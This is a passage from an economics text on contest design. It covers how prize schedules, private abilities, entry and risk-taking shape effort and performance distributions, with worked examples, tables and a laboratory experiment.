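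Differences in value are equivalent to differences in cost. A bidder who values the object at v and pays x for a bid of x behaves like a contestant who values the prize at 1 and bears a cost of x/v.

### The bidding rule with several prizes

*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) works out how an organiser should divide a fixed prize budget to maximise expected total effort. Effort x costs a player a·c(x). All players share the function c, but each privately knows their own multiplier a, which is drawn independently from a range between a positive minimum and 1. A lower a means higher ability.

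In the symmetric equilibrium, abler players exert more effort. Consider a player who is abler than a share q of the population, and let a(q) be this player's multiplier. The player beats each rival with probability q and has an expected prize of Φ(q), the benefit function used throughout. Copying the effort x(s) of someone at quantile s would yield Φ(s) − a(q)c(x(s)). For s = q to be the best choice, c(x(q)) must rise with q at the rate Φ′(q)/a(q). The least able player exerts no effort, so

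c(x(q)) = Ψ(q), where Ψ(q) = ∫ Φ′(s)/a(s) ds from 0 to q,

and effort has quantile function Q(q) = c⁻¹(Ψ(q)). If a = 1 for everyone, Ψ is just Φ and the formula is the one for identical players.

Call Ψ(q) the base cost, meaning what the effort would cost a player with a = 1. The actual spending is a(q)Ψ(q). The distribution of base cost does not depend on c, so the earlier rule about curvature works for base cost as it did for spending. But the average base cost is no longer the same for every schedule. It equals

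∫ (1 − q)Φ′(q)/a(q) dq from 0 to 1,

because an increase in Ψ at quantile q is passed on to the share 1 − q of players who are abler. With a = 1 this is 1/n however the organiser divides the budget among the ranks above last. With private abilities, 1/a(q) rises with q, so it matters where Φ is steep.

In Moldovanu and Sela's main example there are three players and a is uniform from ½ to 1, so a(q) = 1 − q/2. Each unit of first prize adds −4q − 8 ln(1 − q/2) to Ψ(q), an amount that is positive and increasing in q. Each unit of second prize adds 8q + 12 ln(1 − q/2), which is positive up to about q = 0.91 and negative above that. It is negative for the most able players because they will probably come first, and a second prize reduces what they lose if they don't.

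So adding a second prize on top of the existing first prize makes the most able 9% of players work less, which could not happen with identical players. Doubling every prize still doubles Ψ and so raises effort at every quantile. Under linear costs, the new second prize raises effort in the second-order sense by the single-crossing test, because it raises average effort and narrows the distribution at both ends. Goel shows that this result depends on the distribution of marginal costs. If the density is increasing, so that most players are relatively unproductive, a larger intermediate prize raises effort in the second-order sense. If the density is decreasing, a larger intermediate prize lowers effort in the increasing convex order.

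### One prize or several

Suppose the organiser moves a little money from rank j to first place. Φ then changes in proportion to φ₁(q) − φⱼ(q), where φₖ(q) is again the probability of finishing k-th. This difference starts at zero, falls, and then rises to 1, so the slope of Φ decreases at low q and increases at high q. If players are identical, the effects of these two changes on average base cost cancel. If 1/a(q) rises with q, the increase in slope gets more weight than the decrease, and average base cost goes up.

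Ψ falls for less able players and rises for abler ones, crossing its old values once, and its mean rises. By the single-crossing test, base cost rises in the increasing convex order, and so does effort if c is linear or concave. Winner-take-all then produces at least as much effort as any other division of the budget, in the increasing convex order and hence on average. Moldovanu and Sela proved this for average effort under any distribution of abilities. They add that an organiser who regards effort as waste, as in lobbying, should do the opposite, which with two prizes and linear costs means making the prizes equal.

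Under convex costs the extra spread works against the organiser. To test whether a second prize helps, start from winner-take-all and move a small amount from first place to second. If h is the inverse of c, average effort changes at the rate

∫ h′(Ψ(q)) · [Ψ₂(q) − Ψ₁(q)] dq from 0 to 1,

where Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ are the contributions of one unit of first and second prize. When c is convex, h′ is largest at low efforts, and the players who make low efforts are the ones whom the second prize motivates. Moldovanu and Sela show that, with at most two prizes allowed, two are better than one exactly when this integral is positive. In the three-player example it is 0.19 if effort x costs a·x². They put the best split at roughly 0.63 for first place and 0.37 for second.

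| Average effort per player | 1, 0, 0 | 0.63, 0.37, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost a·x | 0.455 | 0.404 | 0.386 |
| Cost a·x² | 0.573 | 0.596 | 0.594 |

With identical players and quadratic costs, an equal split would be best. When ability is private, the best split gives more to first place, but not the whole prize. In the second row, the best split is only 4% better than a single prize and barely better than equal prizes.

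In the quadratic example, an entry fee does not remove the need for a second prize, even though it would exclude the weak players whom that prize encourages. Moldovanu and Sela calculate that, with a single prize, any fee reduces total effort, so two prizes without a fee are better than one prize with or without a fee. Zhang (2024), in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for winner-take-all to be best under convex costs, and finds that several prizes of descending size may be better when that condition fails.

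### When there are only a few types

*The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2025) studies contests in which each player's private ability is one of finitely many types. This case lies between contests with identical players, who randomise, and contests with a continuous range of private abilities, in which players follow a fixed rule. With finitely many types, both kinds of behaviour appear together.

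Players' types run from 1, the least able, to K, the most able. Type k has probability pₖ and cost function cₖ, and abler types have a lower marginal cost at every effort. The probability that a player's type is k or lower is Pₖ. In the symmetric equilibrium, type k randomises its effort over the interval from bₖ₋₁ to bₖ, with b₀ = 0, because a player may face rivals of the same type. The intervals meet only at their ends because two types can't both be indifferent between the same two efforts. The higher effort raises both types' expected prize by the same amount but raises the abler type's cost by less.

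A player of type k with effort x beats all less able rivals, and beats rivals of the same type with probability Fₖ(x). If uₖ is the type's equilibrium payoff, indifference requires

Φ(Pₖ₋₁ + pₖFₖ(x)) − cₖ(x) = uₖ

throughout the interval. One can solve this from the bottom up. The least able type gets u₁ = 0, so b₁ is the effort at which c₁(b₁) = Φ(P₁). The next type could also choose b₁, which gives its payoff, u₂ = Φ(P₁) − c₂(b₁). Its upper limit b₂ then follows from Φ(P₂) − c₂(b₂) = u₂, and so on up to type K.

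For example, suppose four players compete for a budget of 1. Each is equally likely to be ordinary, with a cost of 1 per unit of effort, or able, with a cost of ½. Under winner-take-all, Φ(q) = q³, so Φ(½) = 0.125. Ordinary players draw efforts between 0 and 0.125. An able player who chose an effort of 0.125 would win 0.125 on average at a cost of 0.0625, so able players have a payoff of 0.0625, and their efforts range from 0.125 to 1.875.

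If two prizes of ½ replace the single prize, Φ(½) rises to 0.25 and the able players' payoff doubles to 0.125. Their efforts range only from 0.25 to 0.75. There are two able players on average, so total spending averages 1 − 2(0.0625) = 0.875 with one prize and 1 − 2(0.125) = 0.75 with two.

### Moving money up the ranking

With linear costs and two types, let P be the probability that a player is of the less able type. Baranski and Goel's condition is that moving money from rank j + 1 to rank j raises average effort if

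P < (n − j)/(n − 1),

and lowers it if P is greater. For j = 1 the right-hand side is 1, so moving money from second place to first always helps. With four players, moving money from third place to second helps only if fewer than two-thirds of players are ordinary. The following figures use the costs above.

| Prizes | Average effort, 50% ordinary | Average effort, 80% ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.422 | 0.295 |
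| ½, ½, 0, 0 | 0.328 | 0.257 |
| ½, ¼, ¼, 0 | 0.305 | 0.262 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

Going from the third row to the second moves ¼ from third place to second. When 80% of players are ordinary, this lowers the average effort of ordinary players by 0.012 and raises that of able players by 0.024. There are four times as many ordinary players, so the overall average falls. When half the players are able, the overall average rises. Making prizes more unequal therefore does not always raise average effort, although the most unequal schedule is still the best.

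If all four players were ordinary, every row would be 0.250. Baranski and Goel prove that, under linear costs, winner-take-all becomes the only optimal schedule once there are two types, however similar. Sisak conjectured in a 2009 survey that several prizes might be best when types are discrete, and this result disproves the conjecture for types drawn from a common distribution. The result holds because any increase in the weight 1/a(q) in the formula for average base cost breaks the tie in favour of first place.

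With a slight increase, though, it fails by only a small margin. If half the players have costs 1% lower than the rest, average effort is 0.2517 under winner-take-all and 0.2502 under equal-except-last. A moderately convex cost function has a much larger effect. With four identical players and a cost of x², average effort is 0.400 under winner-take-all and 0.486 under equal-except-last. Lowering the cost by 1% for some of them changes these figures by at most about half a percent. An organiser who is confident that costs are clearly convex and abilities are nearly equal should still spread the prizes.

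For curved costs, Baranski and Goel assume that type k's cost is aₖc(x), and consider moving money from one rank to a better one. They require that the better rank be first place, or that the transfer not raise the ablest type's payoff. Then:

- if the transfer raises average effort under linear costs, or leaves it unchanged, it does not lower average effort under any concave c;
- if the transfer lowers average effort under linear costs, or leaves it unchanged, it does not raise average effort under any convex c.

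The condition on the most able type's payoff ensures that base cost falls at low quantiles and rises at all higher ones. If the most able players kept more surplus, base cost could fall again at the highest quantiles, and the curvature of c would no longer determine the direction of the effect.

The concave half is useful. It makes winner-take-all optimal for every concave c, and in the four-player example it also covers transfers from third place to second when at most half the players are ordinary. The convex half turns out to be empty unless the players are identical. To see this, let D(q) = φᵢ(q) − φⱼ(q) be the change in Φ per unit moved from rank j to a better rank i, and let q* be the point where D turns from negative to positive. Each step up in ability, at P, changes the ablest type's payoff in proportion to D(P), and changes average base cost in proportion to

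∫ D(q) dq from P to 1 + (P − q*)D(P) − (1 − q*)D(P).

The integral is positive and the second term is never negative. Summing over all the steps shows that a transfer that does not raise the ablest type's payoff must raise average base cost, and therefore average effort under linear costs. Any transfer to first place also raises both. The convex half requires a non-positive effect, which no transfer that meets the condition has, so one has to calculate the effect of a transfer when costs are convex and abilities are private. In the two-type example, moving money from third place to second raises the able players' payoff once P exceeds ½, but lowers average effort only once P exceeds ⅔.

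### A newcomer no longer discourages everyone

With identical players and fixed prizes, a newcomer lowered effort at every quantile. The all-pay auction with uniform values shows how private information changes this. With n bidders, the bid at quantile q is

(n − 1)qⁿ/n,

which is q²/2 for two bidders and 2q³/3 for three. The two functions cross at q = ¾, where both equal 9/32. Below that point a third bidder lowers bids, and above it the third bidder raises them. The mean is 1/6 in both cases. By the single-crossing test the third bidder causes a pure spread, and neither distribution first-order dominates the other.

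The effect of entry therefore depends on the curvature of costs, as the effect of prize inequality did among identical players. Suppose the bid is the amount c(x) that a player spends on effort x. Adding a third player lowers average effort from 0.354 to 0.327 if c(x) = x², but raises it from 0.050 to 0.063 if c(x) = √x.

Identical players have no surplus, so when a newcomer reduces their chance of winning, they can only bid less. A bidder with a value of 1 does have a surplus to give up. This bidder bids ½ against a single rival and keeps a surplus of ½, but against two rivals bids 2/3 to stay ahead and keeps 1/3. Bidders with middling values have much less surplus to give up, and their chances of winning fall by more.

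The means happen to be equal when the number of bidders rises from two to three and values are uniform. Each further bidder lowers the average bid, to 0.15 with four bidders, but still raises the highest bids. The bids with n bidders then second-order dominate those with n + 1, and average effort per player falls for every convex c.

The first-order ranking gradually returns as the differences between bidders' private values shrink. If values have the cdf vᵐ, the bid functions for two and three bidders cross at the quantile q = (2m + 1)/(2m + 2), which approaches 1 as m grows and values become more alike. With m = 10, adding a third bidder lowers bids at every quantile below 0.955.

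The contrast with known values is sharper for the highest bid, which falls with each added contestant when values are known. When values are private and uniform, the highest of the n bids is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 − 1/n, so each added contestant raises it in the first-order sense. The highest effort therefore rises too, for any cost function.

| Expected highest bid | 2 bidders | 3 bidders | 10 bidders | Limit |
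|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value known to be 1 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| Private values, uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.450 | 0.500 |

Both distributions approach the uniform distribution from 0 to 1, from opposite sides. Murto and Välimäki prove that the limit is the same for any continuous distribution of private values on that range. In the limit, the k-th highest bid averages 1/2ᵏ, so the winner pays half of the total, and a bidder with any fixed value below 1 bids almost nothing. The advice to invite exactly two designers can therefore be wrong when their abilities are private. Zhang finds that under convex costs, admitting as many participants as possible always maximises total effort.

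Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, use field data to test how extra contestants affect performance. They show that in Moldovanu and Sela's model with linear costs, extra contestants leave the effort of the least able unchanged, reduce effort in the middle of the ability range and raise it at the top. They examine 755 programming contests with cash prizes on the platform TopCoder, which assigned 2,775 contestants at random to rooms of 15 to 20 people. Increasing the number of competitors from 17 to 19 had no detectable effect on the scores of the least skilled, lowered scores in the middle and raised those of the most skilled. More than 95% of the observations lie below the skill level at which the estimated effect turns positive.

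A model with identical players can't produce this pattern. However, the contests fit a model with private ability less closely than they seem to. Contestants could see the names and skill ratings of everyone in their room, so only how well each person's skills suited that day's problems could have been private. The scores also measure speed and correctness rather than effort.

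## Choosing risk when average performance is fixed

A fund manager who cannot beat the market on average can still choose how much risk to take. Tracking the market almost guarantees a middling rank, while a few large bets may put the manager at the top or the bottom. In this kind of contest, players compete only through their choice of risk, not through effort.

In the standard model, each of n identical players chooses a probability distribution for their performance. They may choose any distribution over nonnegative values with mean μ, which is the same for everyone, and all such distributions cost the same. Each player's performance is an independent draw from their distribution, and prizes depend on rank. Myerson (1993), in *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, solved an early version in which candidates make promises to voters. *Winning ways*,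 by Fang and colleagues, analyses contests with any list of prizes and tests the predictions in a laboratory.

### The equilibrium

If every rival's performance has cdf F, a performance of x earns an expected prize of Φ(F(x)), where Φ is the benefit function. A player who sometimes performs at 10 could instead perform at 5 or 15 with equal odds, without changing the average. If the expected prize at 10 were below the average of the expected prizes at 5 and 15, this swap would raise the player's expected prize. If it were above, the reverse swap would. In equilibrium, neither swap can raise the expected prize, so the expected prize must be a linear function of performance over the range that players use.

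Ties have probability zero, and the range of performance starts at zero and has no gaps, for much the same reasons as in the all-pay contest. Performance that does not improve a player's rank is not directly penalized, but it uses up part of the fixed average that would be more useful elsewhere.

A performance of zero finishes last and earns vₙ. By symmetry each player earns the average prize, v̄, and because the expected prize is linear, a performance of exactly μ must earn v̄ too. These two points determine the line:

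Φ(F(x)) = vₙ + (v̄ − vₙ)x/μ, so Q(p) = μ[Φ(p) − vₙ]/(v̄ − vₙ).

When the prizes total 1 and last place receives nothing, this simplifies to Q(p) = nμΦ(p). Two players competing for one prize therefore each choose the uniform distribution from 0 to 2μ. Fang and colleagues prove that no other symmetric equilibrium exists.

Against rivals who play this way, a player earns v̄ from any distribution on the same range with mean μ, including a performance of μ for certain. But if everyone chose μ for certain, a player in a winner-take-all contest could nearly always win by performing slightly above μ with 99% probability and at zero otherwise.

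The formula is that of an all-pay contest with linear costs, multiplied by nμ, as Kim and colleagues also point out. In the all-pay contest, each unit of effort has the same cost. Here a player can perform better in one event only by performing worse in another, so the fixed average acts as a constant cost per unit of performance.

Doubling every prize doubles effort in the all-pay contest with linear costs, but it does not change performance when average performance is fixed at μ. Doubling μ doubles performance at every quantile, which is a first-order increase, but the players still share the same prizes and are no better off.

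Changing the prizes leaves the mean at μ, so it cannot produce a first-order increase or decrease. The convex order is therefore the natural tool for comparing the equilibria.

### Campaign promises

In Myerson's election model, each candidate has a fixed budget averaging 1 per voter and draws the promise to each voter independently from a distribution. Voters rank the candidates by what each has promised them. Many voting rules turn this ranking into points, which act as the prizes, and *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999) describes several of them. Plurality voting gives one point to a voter's favourite and none to the rest, so it corresponds to winner-take-all. Under single-negative voting, each voter votes against one candidate, which corresponds to equal-except-last. Borda voting gives points that fall in equal steps from the first rank to the last.

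With three candidates, the equilibrium promises are as follows.

| | Plurality | Borda | Single-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile function of promises | 3p² | 2p | 3p − 3p²/2 |
| Highest promise | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Voters promised less than half the average | 41% | 25% | 18% |
| Share of the budget promised to the most favoured tenth | 27% | 19% | 15% |

The voters are identical, so these inequalities come entirely from competition between candidates. With ten candidates under plurality voting, the most favoured tenth of voters would receive 65% of the total a candidate promises.

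Myerson found that in elections for several seats, candidates make the most unequal promises under voting rules that can guarantee minorities some representation. According to Fang and colleagues, he relied on the highest promise to compare inequality. Their results on prizes strengthen his conclusion to the convex order, and hence to every standard measure of inequality.

The highest promise also determines whether candidates will support a public good. In Myerson's lecture, the winner can spend the budget on something worth B to every voter instead of on individual promises. If B is 2 and all three candidates support the public good under plurality, one of them could instead promise 2.1 to 48% of voters and nothing to the others. That candidate would win those voters, rather than the expected third of the vote. All candidates support the public good in equilibrium only if B is at least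 the highest promise in the table, so under plurality the public good has to be worth three times its cost.

Giertz uses the same model to compare plurality with proportional representation. Parties make the same promises under both systems, but for any given number of parties, incomes after the election are more unequal under plurality. This is presumably because a single winner carries out one set of promises, while parties that share power carry out an average of several.

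### Inequality measured from the last prize

Every contestant is sure to get at least the last prize, so that amount cannot influence anyone's choices. Fang and colleagues therefore subtract it from every prize and call the remainder the real gain. The equilibrium depends only on how the total real gain is divided among the ranks. They prove that performance becomes more spread out, in the convex order, whenever this division becomes more unequal. If last place gets nothing, this follows from the earlier result on all-pay contests with linear costs.

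When last place gets a prize, making the prizes more equal can lead contestants to take more risk. For example, Fang and colleagues start with prizes of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and move ¾ from the first prize to the last.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prizes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of total real gain | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| New prizes | 3.25 | 3 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Share of total real gain | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 0 |

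Third place is now barely better than last, so a player has less to lose by finishing last. The quantile function changes from 2μp to μ(p + 3p² − 2p³), which is lower below the median and higher above it. The standard deviation rises from 0.58μ to 0.64μ.

In an all-pay contest with linear costs, the same transfer would halve average effort, from 1.5 to 0.75. An organiser who raises the last prize to calm a contest could therefore reduce effort if contestants choose how hard to work, but increase gambling if they choose how much risk to take.

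Punishing poor performers has a similarly uneven effect on risk-taking. Suppose four managers compete for rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 1. The standard deviation of performance is 0.82μ. If the firm cuts the last reward to zero, it falls to 0.58μ, because third place now pays more than last. If the firm then cuts the third reward to zero as well, third place again pays no more than last, and the standard deviation rises to 0.77μ. Fang and colleagues prove that, in general, a penalty for last place alone reduces risk-taking or leaves it unchanged, and extending the penalty to further ranks increases it. A fund company that dismisses only its worst manager each year may thus see less risk-taking than one that dismisses the bottom two.

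### More contestants and larger contests

Adding contestants who compete for the same prizes also makes performance more spread out. In an all-pay contest with identical players, entry lowered effort at every quantile. Here it lowers the low quantiles of each rival's performance and raises the high ones. With one prize, Q(p) = nμpⁿ⁻¹, so adding a third player changes Q(p) from 2μp to 3μp², which is lower when p is below ⅔ and higher when p is above ⅔.

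The expected best performance with one prize is n²μ/(2n − 1), or 1.33μ with two players and 1.8μ with three. The best of three draws from the two-player distribution would average only 1.5μ, so more than half of the increase comes from the extra risk that players take when there are three of them.

This argument for open entry assumes that each new player adds μ to total capacity. If the players instead had to share a fixed total capacity M, the expected best performance would be nM/(2n − 1). This falls as n grows, so entry would hurt an organiser who uses only the best result. For M = 1, the expression equals the expected highest effort in a winner-take-all contest with linear costs.

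Multiplying players and prizes by the same factor makes performance cluster around a few levels, as spending did in the scaled-up all-pay contests.

### The shape of the risk

Two distributions of performance can be equally spread out but differ in shape, depending on where the gaps between prizes fall. Where the gap between successive prizes is large, overtaking a rival is worth a lot, so the expected prize can rise at a constant rate only if few rivals are nearby. Under winner-take-all the only gap is at the top, so the distribution is positively skewed, with many poor results and a few outstanding ones. Under equal-except-last the only gap is at the bottom, so players usually perform near the top and occasionally do very badly. With several equal winners and several equal losers, the only gap is in the middle, so few performances fall there and the density is U-shaped. Much of the literature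 assumes a bell-shaped distribution, but that requires gaps at both ends of the prize list.

In an earlier model by Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), contestants could choose only symmetric distributions. They took the greatest possible risk if fewer than half of them could win, and no risk if more than half could. When contestants can also choose skewed distributions, they always take some risk but never the maximum, and whether their distributions are positively or negatively skewed depends on whether fewer or more than half of them can win.

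More unequal prizes do not always produce more skew. Prizes of 3, 3, 0 and 0 are more unequal than 3, 2, 1 and 0, but both lead to symmetric distributions. Fang and colleagues show that skew increases if the gaps between prizes grow proportionally more towards the top. When the means are equal, this kind of increase in skew also implies an increase in the convex order.

### The laboratory experiment

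Fang and colleagues ran their experiment at Wuhan University in February and March 2023 with 336 students. Each student took part in one of seven contests: 24 in the two-player contest, 48 in each of five four-player contests, and 72 in the six-player contest. Groups stayed the same for 20 rounds. After each round, students saw everyone's performance, rank and prize, but not the distributions the others had chosen. Students received a fee for showing up plus their earnings from one randomly selected round, for an average of 82 yuan for about 90 minutes.

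Students chose their distributions on a screen called a distribution builder. They placed 100 markers, each worth a probability of 1%, on whole numbers from 0 to 50. A marker on the number k used k units of a 900-unit budget, so average performance could be at most 9. Putting every marker on 9 was the safe choice. The tool recorded the whole distribution, so researchers didn't have to infer it from a few draws, and students could adjust more than the variance.

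The table compares the equilibrium with the averages across students and rounds. The skewness coefficient is positive when the long tail is on the high side.

| Prizes, highest first | Standard deviation: predicted | Observed | Skewness: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370, 10, 10, 10 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 270, 90, 30, 10 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| 190, 130, 70, 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0 | −0.19 |
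| 150, 140, 100, 10 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| 130, 130, 130, 10 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −1.06 | −0.97 |
| 370, 10 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 370, 370, 370, 10, 10, 10 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0 | −0.42 |

The five four-player contests have the same prize total and the same last prize, and their observed standard deviations follow the predicted order. Eight of the ten pairwise differences are significant at the 1% level, and the same holds for skewness. The exceptions are the second row against the third and the fourth against the fifth. The fourth and fifth rows are predicted to differ by only 0.7 in standard deviation, so it is unsurprising that their difference is not significant. The second and third are predicted to differ by 2.3, but the observed difference is only 0.5.

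Risk aversion can explain only part of that shortfall. A student whose utility is the square root of the prize would treat the second schedule as less unequal than it is, and the predicted standard deviation would fall from 7.5 to 6.3. But the prediction for the third schedule would also fall, from 5.2 to 4.5, and students given that schedule chose 5.4.

As predicted, adding two players to the two-player contest raised the standard deviation and skewness. The increases were 3.0 and 0.56, both significant at the 1% level, but the predicted increases were 5.0 and 1.06, so students responded by little more than half as much as predicted.

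The theory predicts that tripling the two-player contest raises the standard deviation by 1.6, but the standard deviation fell by 0.2, a change that is not significant (p = 0.59). In the last ten rounds, when players had more experience, the change was −0.3. Skewness fell by 0.26, although the theory predicts no change.

There was some sign of the predicted clustering. Students put 13% of the probability on 8, 9 and 10 in the six-player contest and 17% in the two-player contest, and they put slightly more on zero in the six-player contest. Fang and colleagues suggest that extreme choices in the two-player contest hid the effect on dispersion. In equilibrium nobody in either contest performs above 18, but students put 7% of the probability there in the two-player contest and 3.5% in the six-player one. This would help explain why the two-player figure is too high, but not why the six-player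 figure is too low.

Students who described themselves as risk-seeking chose a standard deviation about 0.5 higher in these two contests. With only two prize levels, attitudes to money should make no difference, because everyone wants the highest chance of the better prize. Some students may have liked or disliked a spread-out distribution for its own sake.

The researchers tested standard deviations, which cannot establish the convex order on their own. They also rejected the hypothesis that students' choices matched the equilibrium distribution in every contest. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of the effects of prize inequality and entry, but not the exact distributions the theory predicts.

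### When more risk is better

An organiser benefits from more spread in performance when the value of the contest is a convex function of each player's performance, as when the organiser uses only the best entry or the best few. Fang and colleagues conclude that such an organiser should concentrate rewards on the top performer, and that merging small contests into a large one helps. When the value is concave in each player's performance, the organiser benefits from less spread. For example, risk-averse investors are worse off when their managers gamble, and a regulator who cares about the weakest bank wants every bank to avoid very bad results. In these cases more equal prizes help, and fewer competitors may too.

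However, some investors may not want less risk. Fang and colleagues note that some like positively skewed, lottery-like returns, and these investors are the least likely to diversify. Most of the harm from the managers' contest falls on them, but they also get some of the skewness they like.

An organiser who wants to raise the performance at a middle rank may do best by also rewarding lower ranks. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) considers a platform that earns a share of the second-highest bid and rewards bidders by rank. The platform's best scheme splits the rewards equally between the top two. With ten players, the best way to raise the fifth-highest performance is to reward the top seven equally. The expected fifth-highest performance is then 1.26μ, compared with 1.17μ if only the top five share the budget and 0.22μ under winner-take-all. Money for fifth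 place raises it most, but a worse rank cannot receive a larger prize, so the top four must each get at least as much. Money for sixth and seventh place raises it more than money for first and second, so including those ranks helps.

Nutz and Zhang derive the equilibrium from a model in which each player watches a randomly moving quantity, such as the value of a portfolio, and decides when to stop. If the quantity has no upward or downward trend, its average value when the player stops equals its starting value, so the contest is the one with a fixed mean. If the quantity trends downward, gambling lowers a player's average result, because a player who waits longer for a good result loses more on average.

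Mathematically, a downward trend acts like a convex cost of effort. The players' choices then fix the average of an exponential function of performance rather than average performance. More unequal prizes spread out this exponential quantity, and performance is a concave function of it. Performance under more equal prizes is therefore second-order dominant, so risk-averse and risk-neutral organisers both prefer it. An upward trend reverses the curvature, and more unequal prizes then raise performance in the increasing convex order. Nutz and Zhang derive these results from a theorem that the two cdfs cross exactly once whenever one prize schedule is more unequal than the other. The seven-player example with three crossings contradicts that theorem, but the convex-order argument does not need it.

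Suppose three managers start at 1 in a market with a downward trend of ½ and a variance of 1 per unit of time. Average performance is 0.95 under equal-except-last and 0.84 under winner-take-all. But the expected best performance is higher under winner-take-all, at 1.34 against 1.19. Nutz and Zhang find that winner-take-all maximises the expected best performance whatever the trend, provided an upward trend is not so strong that players never want to stop. A company commissioning a single design would accept the lower average, but clients with money spread across all three managers would not.

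## Choosing effort and risk together

Many contestants choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. Kim and colleagues motivate a contest with both choices using the Rainhill Trials, which the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held in 1829 to find the best locomotive design. *Cycloped* ran on horse power and was fairly predictable. *Novelty*, the first tank locomotive, might have proved exceptionally powerful or failed completely. *Rocket*, which combined several recent inventions, won. Kim and colleagues find that free risk-taking removes the advantage that shared prizes have when costs are convex.

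The players are identical. Each chooses an effort X at cost c(X) and adds noise that averages zero at every effort level. Output, Y, is effort plus noise, so average output always equals average effort. Prizes go by rank of output, and as before, they sum to one and last place gets nothing. Adding noise has no cost, but output cannot be negative, which limits how much noise a player can add. A player who exerts an effort of 1 can produce 0 or 2 with equal odds, or 10 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise, but not −1 or 3 with equal odds.

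### Random effort or random results

Suppose a player wants an output of 0 or 2 with equal odds. The player can toss a coin and exert effort of either 0 or 2, or exert effort of 1 for certain and add noise that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If effort x costs √x, the coin toss costs about 0.71 on average and the certain effort costs 1. If effort x costs x², the coin toss costs 2 on average and the certain effort costs 1.

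With strictly concave costs, players therefore never add noise, and the contest is the same as one without risk-taking. More unequal prizes then raise output in the increasing convex order. With strictly convex costs, each player exerts a fixed effort and all the randomness comes from noise.

To find that fixed effort, call it m. Once everyone exerts m, the players are in the fixed-mean contest of the previous section, where an output of y earns y/(nm) on average, up to the top of the range. A player who deviates to effort x expects a payoff of

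x/(nm) − c(x).

This is largest where c′(x) = 1/(nm). In equilibrium x = m, and hence

m·c′(m) = 1/n.

The prize schedule does not appear in this equation. It determines how players gamble, but their gambling always gives an extra unit of effort the same return. More unequal prizes therefore make output more dispersed in the convex order but leave average effort unchanged.

With three players and c(x) = x², the condition is 2m² = 1/3, so m ≈ 0.408. Output at quantile p is 3mΦ(p), where Φ is the benefit function, and the highest output is 3m times the first prize.

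| Three players, cost x² | Winner-take-all | ⅔, ⅓, 0 | Equal-except-last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effort, no risk-taking | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.555 |
| Average effort, free risk-taking | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Top of output range, no risk-taking | 1.000 | 0.816 | 0.707 |
| Top of output range, free risk-taking | 1.225 | 0.816 | 0.612 |
| Expected highest output, no risk-taking | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.668 |
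| Expected highest output, free risk-taking | 0.735 | 0.612 | 0.551 |

Players who can gamble with their results can spread out their output without costly extreme effort, so the penalty that Fang and colleagues found for unequal prizes disappears.

Average effort is lower under all three schedules when players can gamble. An early draft by Kim and colleagues, from 2022, describes two opposing effects. Risk-taking removes the waste of randomised effort but creates moral hazard, since a player can try to get ahead by gambling instead of working. In the three-player example, the second effect is larger. Each player spends 1/6 on effort and wins 1/3 on average, which leaves a payoff of 1/6. Without risk-taking, competition uses up the entire prize.

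Under winner-take-all with n players and quadratic costs, average effort is 2/(n + 1) without risk-taking and 1/√(2n) with it, so risk-taking raises effort when there are six or more players. With ten players, unrestricted risk-taking raises average effort from 0.182 to 0.224 and each player's payoff from zero to 0.05, so both the organiser and the contestants gain. The 2022 draft shows that such improvements are possible, and that a suitable "stop-loss" restriction on gambling would extract the most effort that players could be willing to supply. With three players and quadratic costs, this maximum is 0.577 each, which costs each player 1/3.

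### The effective cost of output

For other cost functions, players may use both random effort and noise. Kim and colleagues handle this by assigning a "virtual cost" ξ(y) to each output level y, chosen so that the average of ξ(Y) equals the minimum cost of producing the distribution of Y.

The effective cost cannot exceed c(y), because a player can produce y directly by exerting effort y. It must also be concave, whatever the shape of c. A player who can produce y can turn it into y − d or y + d with equal odds for free, so the average effective cost of those two outputs cannot exceed the effective cost of y, which is the definition of midpoint concavity.

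Now take any concave function ξ that never exceeds c. If Y is X plus noise, then

E[c(X)] ≥ E[ξ(X)] ≥ E[ξ(Y)].

The first inequality holds because ξ ≤ c, and the second because a spread lowers the average of a concave function. So each such ξ gives a lower bound on the cost of producing Y. Kim and colleagues use a theorem that Dworczak and Martini developed to study information disclosure to show that the highest of these bounds is the minimum cost. Players then exert only efforts at which ξ and c are equal, and use noise to reach the other outputs.

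ξ equals c if c is concave, and is the line tangent to c at the fixed effort m if c is convex. In the quadratic example, this line is 0.816y − 1/6.

Players compete over output as if they were in an all-pay contest without noise in which output y costs ξ(y) − ξ(0). If G is the cdf of output, then

Φ(G(y)) = ξ(y) − ξ(0), up to the value of first prize.

The amount −ξ(0) is each player's equilibrium payoff, which is 1/6 in the quadratic example and zero when c is concave.

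A change in prizes can now affect output in two ways. The *prize effect* is the change in output with the effective cost held fixed. Since the effective cost is concave, the theorem for concave costs implies that more unequal prizes raise output in the increasing convex order. The *effective-cost effect* is the further change when players adjust their mix of effort and noise, which alters ξ. This effect is zero if c is concave, because ξ then always equals c, and also if c is convex, because m is then the same under every schedule.

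### Costs that change curvature

Suppose first that c is convex at low efforts and concave at high ones. The effective cost is then a straight line tangent to c at some low effort m, up to the output where the line meets c again, and equals c beyond that output.

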